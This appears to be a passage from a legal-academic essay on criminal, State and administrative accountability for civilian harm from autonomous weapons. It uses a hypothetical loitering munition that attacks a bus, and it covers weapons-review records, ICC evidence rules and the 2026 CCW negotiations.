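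The prosecutor could still look for other evidence of what the commander knew. The commander may have seen the munition attack a bus in a simulator, read logs of earlier mistakes or heard complaints from operators. Timing also matters, as it did in Zagreb. If television stations reported the strike on the bus that evening and the commander launched another munition into the same streets the next morning, the missing warning would be a much weaker excuse for the second launch. Without such evidence, a court would probably acquit even under the recklessness standard, unless it took literally the phrase in *Galić* about what the attacker "should have been aware" of.

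If the State never reviewed the weapon, prosecutors can still have experts test munitions of the same model after the strike. These tests may reveal the true error rate, but a result that nobody had before the launch cannot prove what the commander knew. Under a virtual certainty standard, a State that never tests its weapons therefore protects its commanders better than a State that tests them carefully. This poses a difficulty for Massingham and McKenzie's argument, which depends on States being willing to create evidence that may later incriminate their own officers.

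Milošević's case shows that judges can sometimes conclude, without a formal test report, that a commander knew about a weapon's faults. Anyone who dealt with the air bombs could see how badly they flew, but a soldier cannot tell from looking at a loitering munition that its software confuses buses with armoured vehicles. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the commander had seen earlier mistakes, or at least knew that nobody had tested the weapon in towns.

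If the commander did know that the munition was untested, the prosecutor has a stronger case than the defence, at least in a busy town. A commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets, knowing that nobody has checked whether it can recognise a bus, is aware of a serious risk. The defence might say that the commander didn't know the weapon's error rate, but a person can be aware of a serious risk without knowing its exact size. The prosecutor's argument would be weaker if the manufacturer had given the commander a convincing but false assurance that the weapon worked in towns.

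### When approval becomes a shield

Weapons reviews might have the opposite effect from the one Massingham and McKenzie hope for. A State could approve its weapons leniently, and any commander accused of an unlawful strike could then point to the lawyers' signatures. Additional official documents would give the commander more protection.

Approval of a weapon does not make a particular attack lawful, because the commander still has to judge each launch. A person who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to attack civilians would be guilty no matter how thoroughly the State had reviewed the weapon.

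A commander could not treat a weapons review approval as an order. Article 33 of the ICC Statute allows a defence of superior orders only if the person was legally obliged to obey the order, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An approval permits commanders to use a weapon within limits, but it does not order anyone to launch it at a given place and time.

The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Approval gives a commander a reason to trust the weapon, and at the ICC even an unreasonable belief can help the defence if the commander honestly held it. A court should accept this argument when the commander relied on a serious review in good faith, since people in the field cannot repeat the tests. It should be more sceptical if the commander knew the approval was a formality, for example because the signature arrived an hour after the request.

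The commander's protection also depends on what the approval contains. A commander who receives only a page with the words "approved for use" can cite it as an excuse but learns nothing about the weapon from it. If the approval includes the error rates, its conditions and the reasons for them, the commander can work out when to stop trusting the weapon. Detailed records therefore protect a careful commander but weaken a careless commander's defence.

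Review records could even incriminate a commander who had complied with every condition of use. Suppose the test report also shows that the munition's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for an armoured vehicle. Drone footage then shows the commander a column of 1,000 refugee vehicles in open country, with no armour among them, and the commander releases enough munitions to search the whole column. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the munitions will attack at least one civilian vehicle is about 99.3%. The real figure may be lower, because the software may confuse only certain models, which the column may not include.

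The commander might have complied with the approval's limits on terrain, flight time and supervision, but would still have known from the footage that only civilians were in the area, and from the test report that the munitions would almost certainly attack some of them. The ICC requires this kind of knowledge, and the prosecutor could prove part of it with the test report that the defence wanted to rely on.

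## What the records can prove against commanders, States, developers and reviewers

Suppose the warning about towns never reached the commander because a staff officer left it out of the unit's instructions. A court would probably acquit the commander. But the testers, the reviewers and the ministry all had the 15% figure, and the commander's superior may have had it too, so a case against one of them may be stronger. The proof it would need about anyone's state of mind varies widely:

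| Route | Who answers | State of mind to prove | Most useful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | The commander's superior | The commander's full mental element, and that the superior knew or should have known of the crime | Reports to the superior about launches in towns |
| Aiding a war crime | Testers, reviewers, manufacturers | At the ICC, usually the purpose of helping the crime | Messages that reveal this purpose |
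| State responsibility | The State | Usually none | The test report and the distribution record |
| Strict liability ("war torts", a proposal) | The State | None | Anything that identifies whose weapon it was |
| Discipline | Members of the armed forces | Often only carelessness | The conditions of use and proof of who received them |

### The commander's superior

Article 28 of the ICC Statute makes superiors criminally responsible for crimes they failed to stop. To convict a colonel in charge of the commander's unit, a prosecutor must prove that:

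1. forces under the colonel's effective command and control committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction;
2. the colonel knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing or about to commit such crimes;
3. the colonel failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities; and
4. the crimes resulted from the colonel's failure to exercise proper control.

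The "should have known" standard is close to negligence and far easier to prove than virtual certainty. Some writers have therefore tried to close the accountability gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias point out that a commander can send an autonomous weapon into battle, restrict it to an area and withdraw it, as with soldiers. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that armies make the same decisions about every weapon. Effective control over subordinates also includes the ability to punish them or hand them over for trial, and nobody can do either to a weapon.

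Jens Ohlin compares an autonomous system to a bureaucracy, whose head can be guilty of what the organisation does because he controls it. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that anyone controls a complex weapon in this way, and notes that Ohlin would still require at least recklessness. Spadaro's reading fits Article 28 better, because the drafters wrote of "forces" and "subordinates", and a bureaucracy, unlike a weapon, is made up of people.

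So the subordinate has to be the commander, who must have committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think an unlawful attack on civilians is enough, even if nobody had the mental element. They compare this to a case where a subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness, that does not excuse the superior. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form an intent. On her view, if the commander lacked the mental element, the colonel is not guilty under Article 28 either.

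In the bus case, this oddly means that a colonel who knew about the warning and kept it from the commander would benefit from the commander's ignorance. If the colonel ordered the launch, the prosecutor could still charge the colonel with their own crime, but at the ICC knowledge of a 15% risk would again not be enough.

Documented limits on a weapon do not by themselves give a superior notice of a crime. Under the ICTY statute, the superior must have "had reason to know" of the crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, explains that the appeal judges in *Blaškić* refused to treat this as a negligence standard and required that information actually available to the superior put him on notice of offences. Malik and colleagues infer that knowing what a system could do would not be enough.

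The ICC's standard is broader, so a colonel could not escape liability just by leaving the file unopened. But the conditions of use describe the munition, not what the commander is doing with it, so the colonel also needs launch reports. A colonel who has read that the munition sometimes attacks buses in towns and then receives weekly reports of launches into towns has clear notice of misuse.

Whether this is notice of a crime depends on the court. If recklessness is enough to convict the commander, the two documents together could also be enough to convict a colonel who did nothing. At the ICC, they would probably prove only that the colonel knew of a failure to take precautions, which is not a crime there. The lower standard of fault for superiors therefore doesn't make up for the higher standard for the people they command. Convicting a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, is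 harder still, because the prosecutor must show that the minister knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

A report of an earlier strike on a bus is more useful. Spadaro accepts that the first unlawful strike may not be a crime by anyone, but says it puts both the operator and the superior on notice about later ones. The superior may then have to take the weapon out of service until engineers have corrected it. Other preventive measures include training operators to deactivate the weapon, requiring reports on its attacks, and limiting where and for how long units may use it. A colonel who took these steps can prove it with dated orders.

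A commander need only take reasonable measures. ICC trial judges convicted Bemba under Article 28 in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do about troops fighting in another country. A colonel with a working radio and the power to ground the munition would find it harder to argue that such limits applied.

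### The State whose forces used the weapon

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions to pay compensation "if the case demands". The party is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whether or not a commander followed the conditions of use.

Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a State's organs, including its army, counts as the State's own. It makes no difference that software picked the bus. If the State gives the munition to a militia instead, the families would generally have to prove that the State had effective control over the operation. In *Nicaragua*, a 1986 case about American support for rebels, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even financing, equipping and organising fighters, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough.

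The families must also show that the State broke a rule. The distribution record that helps to acquit the commander can be the strongest evidence against the State. The State's testers had seen the munition attack buses in towns, and its army issued the munition without telling the unit about this. The State might reply that the Protocol imposes most of the detailed precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that the commander did everything feasible with the information at hand.

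That reply is weak, because it lets a State rely on its own failure to pass on a warning. Parties must also take "constant care" to spare civilians, and Spadaro thinks this duty implies that soldiers and commanders must understand the weapons they use. Still, no international court has decided how far a State must be treated as knowing what its separate offices know.

A missing review may help the commander in a criminal trial, but it is itself a breach by a State that has joined the Protocol. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* cites research by Natalia Jevglevskaja that found poor implementation of Article 36, and adds that most States have no review mechanism. A signature on an empty file may also be a breach, because Article 36 requires the State to "determine" whether the weapon would be unlawful, which it cannot do without information.

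Compensation is harder to obtain for this breach, because a State owes reparation only for the injury that its wrongful act caused. The families would have to show that a proper review would probably have kept the munition out of the town. Tests after the strike can help show this, although they cannot prove what the commander knew. Nine wrong attacks in 60 trials on similar streets, for example, would be good evidence of what reviewers would have discovered. The State could still argue that it would have approved the weapon anyway, or that the commander would have ignored the limits.

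Article 91 does not create a court to hear even a strong claim, and families usually depend on their own government to bring the case. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued the United States at the ICJ. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) recounts that the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and settled in 1996, paying $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did.

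If the strike was lawful, the State owes nothing under these rules. Hathaway and Squires write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (2026) that civilians often receive no compensation even for unlawful harm.

### The duty to investigate

A State can breach its duty to investigate a strike even if the strike was lawful. The Geneva Conventions require States to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches and bring them before a court. Dickinson treats investigating suspected war crimes as a necessary part of that duty. She finds it less clear what the law requires for lesser violations, but the Conventions oblige States to suppress those as well. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, including those that are not war crimes.

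Getting an investigation started can be difficult, because an officer who writes "technical malfunction" on the incident report may conclude that there is no suspected violation. West reports that Afonso Seixas-Nunes distinguishes a malfunction, which is an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an error, which is an unforeseeable software failure. Seixas-Nunes attaches no criminal liability to either, because no human is at fault. But if testers had already recorded three attacks on buses, the failure was foreseeable, and the officer has no good reason to close the file without asking who knew.

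A timeline is the most useful evidence of whether an army met its duty to investigate. If the army received photographs of the burnt bus on Monday and nobody had requested the mission log a month later, the families can argue that it failed to investigate without proving what the log contained. Some lawyers think officers in the chain of command can investigate if nobody interferes, while others argue that independence may require outsiders. An outside investigator seems especially necessary if the review record suggests that headquarters was at fault, because an officer under that headquarters would be investigating the people who write the officer's performance reports.

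### Testers, reviewers and manufacturers

Suppose a tester had changed the error rate for towns from 15% to 2% to help sell the munition. This would rarely be the crime of aiding, even if it helped to kill the passengers. Under Article 25 of the ICC Statute, an aider must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and the tester's purpose was a sale. The ICTY generally required only that aiders knew their help would assist the crime, which is easier to prove, but the tester may not have known where anyone would use the weapon or whether there would be a war.

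A commander who trusts the false 2% figure is also less likely to have the mental element than one who has read the true figure. If the commander therefore committed no crime, the tester cannot have aided one. The tester could still be liable for deliberately using an unwitting commander to commit the crime, like a programmer who secretly makes a weapon target civilians.

A careless report is even further from aiding a crime, because aiding requires acting for the purpose of helping the crime. A reviewer who approves the munition after reading only the summary may be badly at fault, but carelessness does not amount to that purpose. Comparing the legal opinion with the test report would reveal the carelessness, but the reviewer would still have a defence to a charge of aiding.

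A manufacturer faces more legal risk from supporting a weapon during a war than from a report written before it. The ICC can convict someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, knowing that the group intends the crime. In 2014, it convicted Katanga on this basis, partly for helping to supply arms to the militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. If a company receives mission logs that show deliberate attacks on civilians and keeps sending software updates to the same unit, the logs and the version history could prove what it knew and how it helped.

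National law has charges that fit a false report better. In the American armed forces, it is an offence to sign an official statement known to be false with intent to deceive. The signed report is itself evidence of that offence, and prosecutors don't need to connect it to the strike on the bus. Someone who falsifies the record after the strike to mislead the ICC may commit an offence against the court's administration of justice, punishable by up to five years in prison.

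Test results can also decide a civil claim against the manufacturer. The immunity of American contractors depends partly on whether they warned the government of dangers that only they knew about. A manufacturer could therefore lose its immunity by hiding a test report from the Pentagon, while handing the report over would help to preserve it. A claim arising from combat can fail whatever the test records show. The relatives of Flight 655's passengers also sued companies that helped make the ship's Aegis combat system, and in 1992 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal.

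### War torts and strict liability

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Rebecca Crootof proposed an equivalent for war in a 2016 article. She defines a *war tort* as a serious violation of IHL for which the State is responsible, whether or not any individual committed a crime. Under her proposal, States that field autonomous weapons would be *strictly liable* for what the weapons do, so claimants would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

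One of her reasons is that carelessness will be almost impossible to prove when many people have shaped a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. She also compares autonomous weapons with activities that remain dangerous however carefully they are done, for which domestic law often imposes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a State that launched the munition 200 times in open country, within its conditions of use, would probably pay nothing for the four or so wrong attacks it should expect. Under strict liability, it would pay for the unlawful harm they caused, so it would have a reason to launch the munition less often as well as more carefully.

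Crootof thinks States might accept this because paying for a tort does not imply moral guilt. Many States already make voluntary payments. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. She suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue for victims whose governments will not.

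Dickinson asks what the proposal adds, since States are already responsible for violations of IHL that are not crimes. It would mainly remove disputes about whether a State took enough care, and perhaps provide a tribunal. Dickinson's objection about courts is more serious, because States have shown little willingness to let anyone sue them over their wars. Abraham's *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) presents States' near-blanket immunity as a policy choice that legal doctrine does not require, and calls for civilians to be able to use tort law. If that is right, governments could lift the immunity, but they may not want to.

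Strict liability that covers only autonomous weapons could also distort an army's choices. If the State pays only for the munition's mistakes, it has a financial reason to use a tired gun crew instead, even if the crew makes more mistakes. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) avoids much of this problem by proposing that States pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. Under this proposal, the family of the farmer killed beside the tank would have a claim, as would the families of the bus passengers.

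Claimants would need the review record more under the 2016 version than under the 2022 version. In the 2016 version, they still have to show a serious violation, and a State could argue that a reasonable mistake about the bus was not one. The 15% figure would help to rebut that argument. Claimants would also have to prove that the weapon was autonomous, and the technical file or mission log may be the only clear evidence. Under the 2022 version, they would mainly need to prove the harm and whose forces caused it, and a serial number on a fragment might be enough.

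Strict liability would also give a State less reason to avoid testing, because it would have to pay for the harm whether or not a test had revealed the fault. Finding the fault before the munition hit anyone could save it money. The disadvantage is that a State could pay the families promptly without ever opening its records. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why would find this a poor substitute for an investigation.

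### Discipline and reform

Dickinson thinks the debate about autonomous weapons neglects what she calls *administrative accountability*, meaning inquiries, penalties and reforms within the armed forces or the government. None of these requires proof of a war crime.

Her main example involved no autonomous weapon, but it resembles the bus case. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list. The crew had taken off early, before receiving the list, and mistook the hospital for a nearby building held by insurgents. Senior officers had the list and the target's coordinates, but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's entry. The aircraft's video link had also failed.

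American investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to removal from command. The Secretary of Defense also ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training and command systems. It would have been difficult to prosecute officers for failing to compare two sets of coordinates, but their superiors could still discipline them.

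An inquiry could likewise find that the staff officer who left the warning out of the munition's instructions was careless, without asking whether the officer foresaw any deaths. The evidence would be the reviewers' conditions, the shortened instructions and the officer's name on the distribution record. The inquiry could also discipline a tester in uniform who did not report the attacks on buses, or a trainer who did not cover wrong attacks in the course. American commanders can impose extra duties, loss of pay and reduction in rank without a court martial.

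West argues that command and State responsibility are already enough to keep armed forces accountable for their use of AI. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it for its intended use and consistently with IHL, and responded properly if something went wrong. In her view, if any answer is no and a war crime follows, the commander is liable. Establishing the war crime is difficult, however, because a commander can fail all three tests through carelessness alone. Her questions are therefore more useful for disciplining commanders than for convicting them.

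The main objection to military discipline is that the armed forces judge themselves. Human rights organisations wanted prosecutions over Kunduz, and a commander who wants to avoid scandal can issue a reprimand to prevent a trial. Discipline also cannot remove a minister, and it has limited force over a manufacturer's civilian employees. Dickinson admits that much depends on the judgement of the officials in charge, whose independence may be questionable. She wants clearer rules on which incidents with autonomous weapons should lead to penalties, and more independent and transparent inquiries.

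Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the Kunduz investigation for being held in private. He proposed a formal court of inquiry, which could have heard classified evidence in private and much of the rest in public. For the families of the bus passengers, such a hearing might be the only time anyone had to explain why the warning got no further than headquarters.

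## Why review records may be missing, secret or unreliable

So far, the investigators in the bus case have had the munition's whole file. In a real war, the State may never have reviewed the munition, or may refuse to hand over the file. Its officials may also have tested too little to find the problem, or described the problem so vaguely that their report proves nothing.

### How many States review their weapons

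Nobody keeps a register of the States that carry out weapons reviews. Published counts rarely go much above twenty, although more than 170 States have joined Additional Protocol I. Joining the Protocol is also a poor guide to which States carry out reviews. Sweden and the United States set up formal procedures in 1974, three years before States adopted the Protocol, and the United States has never joined it. At the experts' last session, Ukraine's delegate said that some States outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some members have none, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

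These counts measure what governments have disclosed. A State may ask a lawyer about each new weapon without appearing on any list, or publish a procedure and then skip it when a war is going badly.

No State appears to have published the complete legal review of an autonomous weapon. Governments publish their review procedures instead, as the Pentagon did with its directive on autonomy. The few legal opinions that are publicly available concern simpler weapons. In a 1990 opinion on sniper ammunition, for example, an American military lawyer explained that the small opening in the bullet's tip was there to improve accuracy, not to make the bullet expand in the body. Publishing that reasoning did the United States little harm, because knowing the shape of a bullet doesn't help an enemy defend against it. But an enemy who read that an autonomous munition had never been tested against decoys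 would build them.

### The State as buyer, reviewer and investigator

The ministry that wants a munition usually employs the lawyers who review it. The same ministry keeps the review file, decides who may read it, and investigates if the munition harms civilians. This can affect the record even if everyone involved is honest. A lawyer who knows that a brigade is waiting for the munition may accept an inadequate test report, and an investigator may not think to question a colleague's approval.

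The ministry also has reasons to want an honest review. Its own soldiers will be near the munition when it goes wrong, and a weapon that attacks buses wastes warheads meant for tanks. But these reasons are weaker for the faults a court would care about most. An army will want to know whether its munition misses tanks in fog, because missing them could lose a battle. It has less to lose militarily from mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles.

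During the 2026 talks, States disagreed about whether they should keep investigations internal. The experts' draft referred to "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. Peru said it could accept the phrase without "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress violations does not fall exclusively within a State's internal jurisdiction, while Mozambique wanted each State to decide how to carry out the duty. None of them proposed a specific outside investigator.

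### What an international court can obtain

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) settled the basic law on demanding military documents from States in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer. In 1997, Croatia refused to hand over documents and challenged the tribunal's power to demand them. The appeal judges held that the tribunal could not subpoena a State, or an official acting for one, but could issue orders that States had to obey. A State could not refuse just by invoking national security, but the judges could examine sensitive papers in a closed hearing. If the State still refused, the tribunal could only report it to the UN Security Council.

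The judges also required each request to identify specific documents, explain their relevance and avoid placing an undue burden on the State. A request for "everything about the munition" would be too broad, but a prosecutor who has never seen the file may not know that a separate report on the town trials exists. The judges did allow a prosecutor acting in good faith to leave out details such as a document's date or title if there was no way to discover them.

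Blaškić's case shows that secrecy can hurt the accused. The trial judges sentenced him to 45 years in prison in 2000. Documents from the Croatian archives then became available, and in 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. A commander whose army hides the distribution record could face the same danger, because that record may be the only proof that the warning never arrived.

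The ICC has less power over States than the ICTY had. Under Article 93 of its Statute, it can ask member States for official records, and a member may refuse to hand over documents only if they relate to its national security. Almost everything in a weapons file does. Article 72 then sets out what happens:

1. The State and the Court look for a compromise, such as a narrower request, another source, a summary, a version with passages blacked out, or a closed hearing.
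2. If they find none, the State must notify the Court of its reasons, unless explaining them would itself harm its security.
3. If the judges decide that the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence, they may ask for further consultations.
4. If they conclude that the State is breaching its obligations, they may refer it to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of ICC members, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the case to the Court.
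5. They may also draw whatever inference is appropriate about whether a fact exists.

Judges' power to draw inferences from missing records will probably help the defence more than the prosecutor. If the commander's army withholds the distribution record, judges could not fairly infer that the commander had read the warning, since the commander does not control the army's archives and does not have to prove innocence. But they could reasonably accept that the record might have shown that the warning never arrived, and acquit.

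The threat of referral has not stopped every government from withholding records. The ICC prosecutor charged Uhuru Kenyatta, later Kenya's president, over the violence that followed the country's 2007 election. The prosecutor withdrew the charges in December 2014, after a long dispute over Kenya's failure to supply records. In 2016, the judges found that Kenya had not complied and referred it to the Assembly, but the case did not resume.

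States outside the ICC, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, generally have no duty to cooperate with the Court unless they agree to or the Security Council obliges them to. Their secrecy can also allow members that buy weapons from them to withhold records. If a member State bought the munition abroad and the seller's government supplied the test data in confidence, Article 73 requires the buyer to get that government's consent before disclosing the data. If that government is not an ICC member and refuses, the buyer can tell the Court that it is unable to hand the data over.

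A government may offer the prosecutor its file in confidence, only as a source of leads. In 2008, the judges halted the case against Lubanga because the prosecutor held more than 200 documents on such terms, including some that might have helped the defence, and could not disclose them. The case continued only after the providers loosened their conditions. If the munition's distribution record arrived this way, the prosecutor would know that the commander might be innocent but would not be free to tell the commander's lawyers.

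A national military court is much better placed to see the review file, since its judges and lawyers can have security clearance, but it belongs to the same State whose ministry approved the weapon.

### Does the risk of prosecution discourage testing?

A tester who expects a prosecutor to read the report may write "reduced performance in urban terrain" instead of "attacked three buses". An official may even cancel the tests in towns. The ICC requires near certainty that the harm would occur, so a commander who knows nothing about the weapon's errors is less likely to be convicted than one who knows a lot.

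An official who fears a bad result may prefer a very small test to no test, because a small test can easily miss a serious problem. If a munition's true error rate in towns is 15%, five trials have a 44% chance of producing no errors. If the testers run up to three batches of five and file only one without errors, their chance of getting such a batch is 83%. With 60 trials, the chance of no errors is about 1 in 17,000. Five trials without errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%, so they are almost no evidence that the munition is accurate, but an approval form can still report "no errors observed in urban trials", which sounds reassuring.

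Several things reduce the temptation to avoid recording test results. Test reports seldom put their authors at risk of prosecution, because carelessness does not amount to aiding a war crime. The ICC's high threshold also means that honestly reporting a figure of 15% would rarely lead to the commander's conviction, so officials gain little by cancelling weapon trials to protect commanders. A State bound by Article 36 breaches the Protocol if it does not properly review the weapon. The temptation's effect is hard to measure, because nobody records the trials that officials decide not to order.

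Whether ignorance protects anyone depends on the legal rule. Lowering the mental element to recklessness, without changing anything else, would make an accurate report far more dangerous to a commander who ignores it, and so increase the temptation to test less. A rule based on what people *should* have known has the opposite effect, because an official who cancels the town trials cannot plead ignorance of what they would have shown. Geoffrey Corn's proposal to hold procurement officials liable for foreseeable failures in the review process therefore deals with this problem better than a recklessness rule aimed only at commanders.

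After a serious crash, the US Air Force can run two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely, and an accident board collects evidence that lawyers can use. Armies could copy part of this by protecting weapons testers from punishment for unwelcome findings. Keeping the test reports themselves out of court would go too far, because no second inquiry can recreate what the army knew before the launch.

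### What States agreed about reviews and records

Diplomats could have addressed some of these problems in the GGE's text on lethal autonomous weapons. They improved one sentence about reviews but removed the word that mattered most for records.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed legal reviews among the things that States "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", which is odd because Article 36 already obliges most States to conduct them. The draft encouraged States to exchange review practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets, but under it they "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. It did not mention traceability.

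According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The table tracks four provisions into the last week of talks, which began on 31 August.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft before the last changes | What happened in the final days |
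|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, in accordance with their legal obligations | "Must" still stood hours before adoption |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | All four references removed |
| Investigating incidents | States "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms | Similar wording | Chair cut the paragraph to its "essence" |
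| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Still included | Chair deleted the paragraph |

The four technical terms had many supporters, including Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama. France, Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". It would have accepted traceability where the text tied it to explainability, but thought that mentioning explainability alone would be clearer. It argued that "traceable" is a technical term that generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than being able to trace a weapon back to an accountable person.

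Traceability in that narrower sense would still help an investigator a great deal. The version history and the mission log are mostly for reconstructing which software version was aboard, what it had trained on and why it labelled the bus an armoured vehicle. But the British point shows that a weapon could be traceable in this technical sense even if nobody could tell who had read the warning about towns.

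Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking jointly as observers, said that losing the term "traceability" would matter more than losing "predictability", "reliability" or "explainability", because traceability was the idea least represented elsewhere in the text. The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already reflected predictability, the provisions on testing and bias reflected reliability, and the requirement that people can understand the weapons reflected explainability. The two institutions proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, under which States should retain records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had functioned.

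The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, shortened that paragraph the next day. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he said it now contained only what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He also deleted the paragraph on making or transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The deleted paragraph was one of the places where a review would have had a stated consequence, since a State has to assess a weapon before it can know that it must not make or transfer it.

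On the last day, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that despite the word "must", the text creates no new obligations and each State conducts reviews only as its own existing obligations require. Türkiye also rejected any reading that would oblige States to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. For a State outside the Protocol that takes this view, the word "must" changes very little.

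The experts formally adopted the report on Friday 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock, and the meeting actually ended early on Saturday. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions, and noted that the text had also lost its references to design, development and ethics. A few days later, Austria complained about "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

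In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report still contained measures on responsibility and accountability. It also kept the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement gives a State a reason to test a weapon in towns as well as fields. But it concerns what people can understand before an attack, and an army could meet it without keeping a log that anyone could consult afterwards. A commentator for the Lieber Institute thought the report did little more than restate existing IHL, which seems right as far as review records are concerned.

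### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where the 128 member States had to decide by consensus what to do with it. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. In October, 163 States in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted to support negotiating an instrument.

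After talks that ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the conference settled for a weaker mandate. According to Anews, a group of experts has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

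Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that States should choose their own forms of human control. It also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Diplomats said the American delegation, by contrast, had looked for a compromise, according to a Guardian account relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

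The positions of States between these camps are less clear. Antena 3 lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the States that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO States as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that France and Germany were among 42 States that called an earlier draft ready for negotiation in September 2025. Some of the confusion may arise because a government can want to negotiate without having decided that the result should bind it.

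A strong duty to keep or disclose records is unlikely by 2028, because the consensus rule lets any one of the 128 States block it. Some observers and former military officers want States to consider a process outside the Convention. Many States did this in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty. A group of willing States could agree on detailed rules for review records much faster, but those rules would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

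### Proposals for better records

A common standard for reviews is probably the easiest proposal to agree on. The United Kingdom told the experts that voluntary exchanges of review practice could build international confidence in the standards States apply. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that frameworks and toolkits for reviewing cyber weapons could help lawyers review AI systems. Utrecht University and its partner wanted tests to cover "representative and anticipated operational environments", which would rule out testing a munition only in fields if its users expect to fight in towns.

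A standard list of documents is more realistic than a maximum error rate, which states are unlikely to agree on. A single rate would also be a poor fit for weapons as different as a ship's defensive gun and a loitering munition. If every file contained a test plan, raw counts for each kind of terrain, a list of untested conditions and a distribution record, a prosecutor could name those documents without having seen them and so satisfy a rule like the one in *Blaškić*. A missing document would also be easier to notice. Officials might still fill in every heading and learn nothing, so the raw counts matter more than the conclusions.

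Buchan argues that Article 36 reviews, properly interpreted, are a "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders how to use technologies such as AI lawfully. If he is right, a ministry that keeps even an excellent opinion from its commanders has misunderstood the review's purpose. A standard could therefore require a short version of the opinion for commanders, with the error rates and the reasons for each condition.

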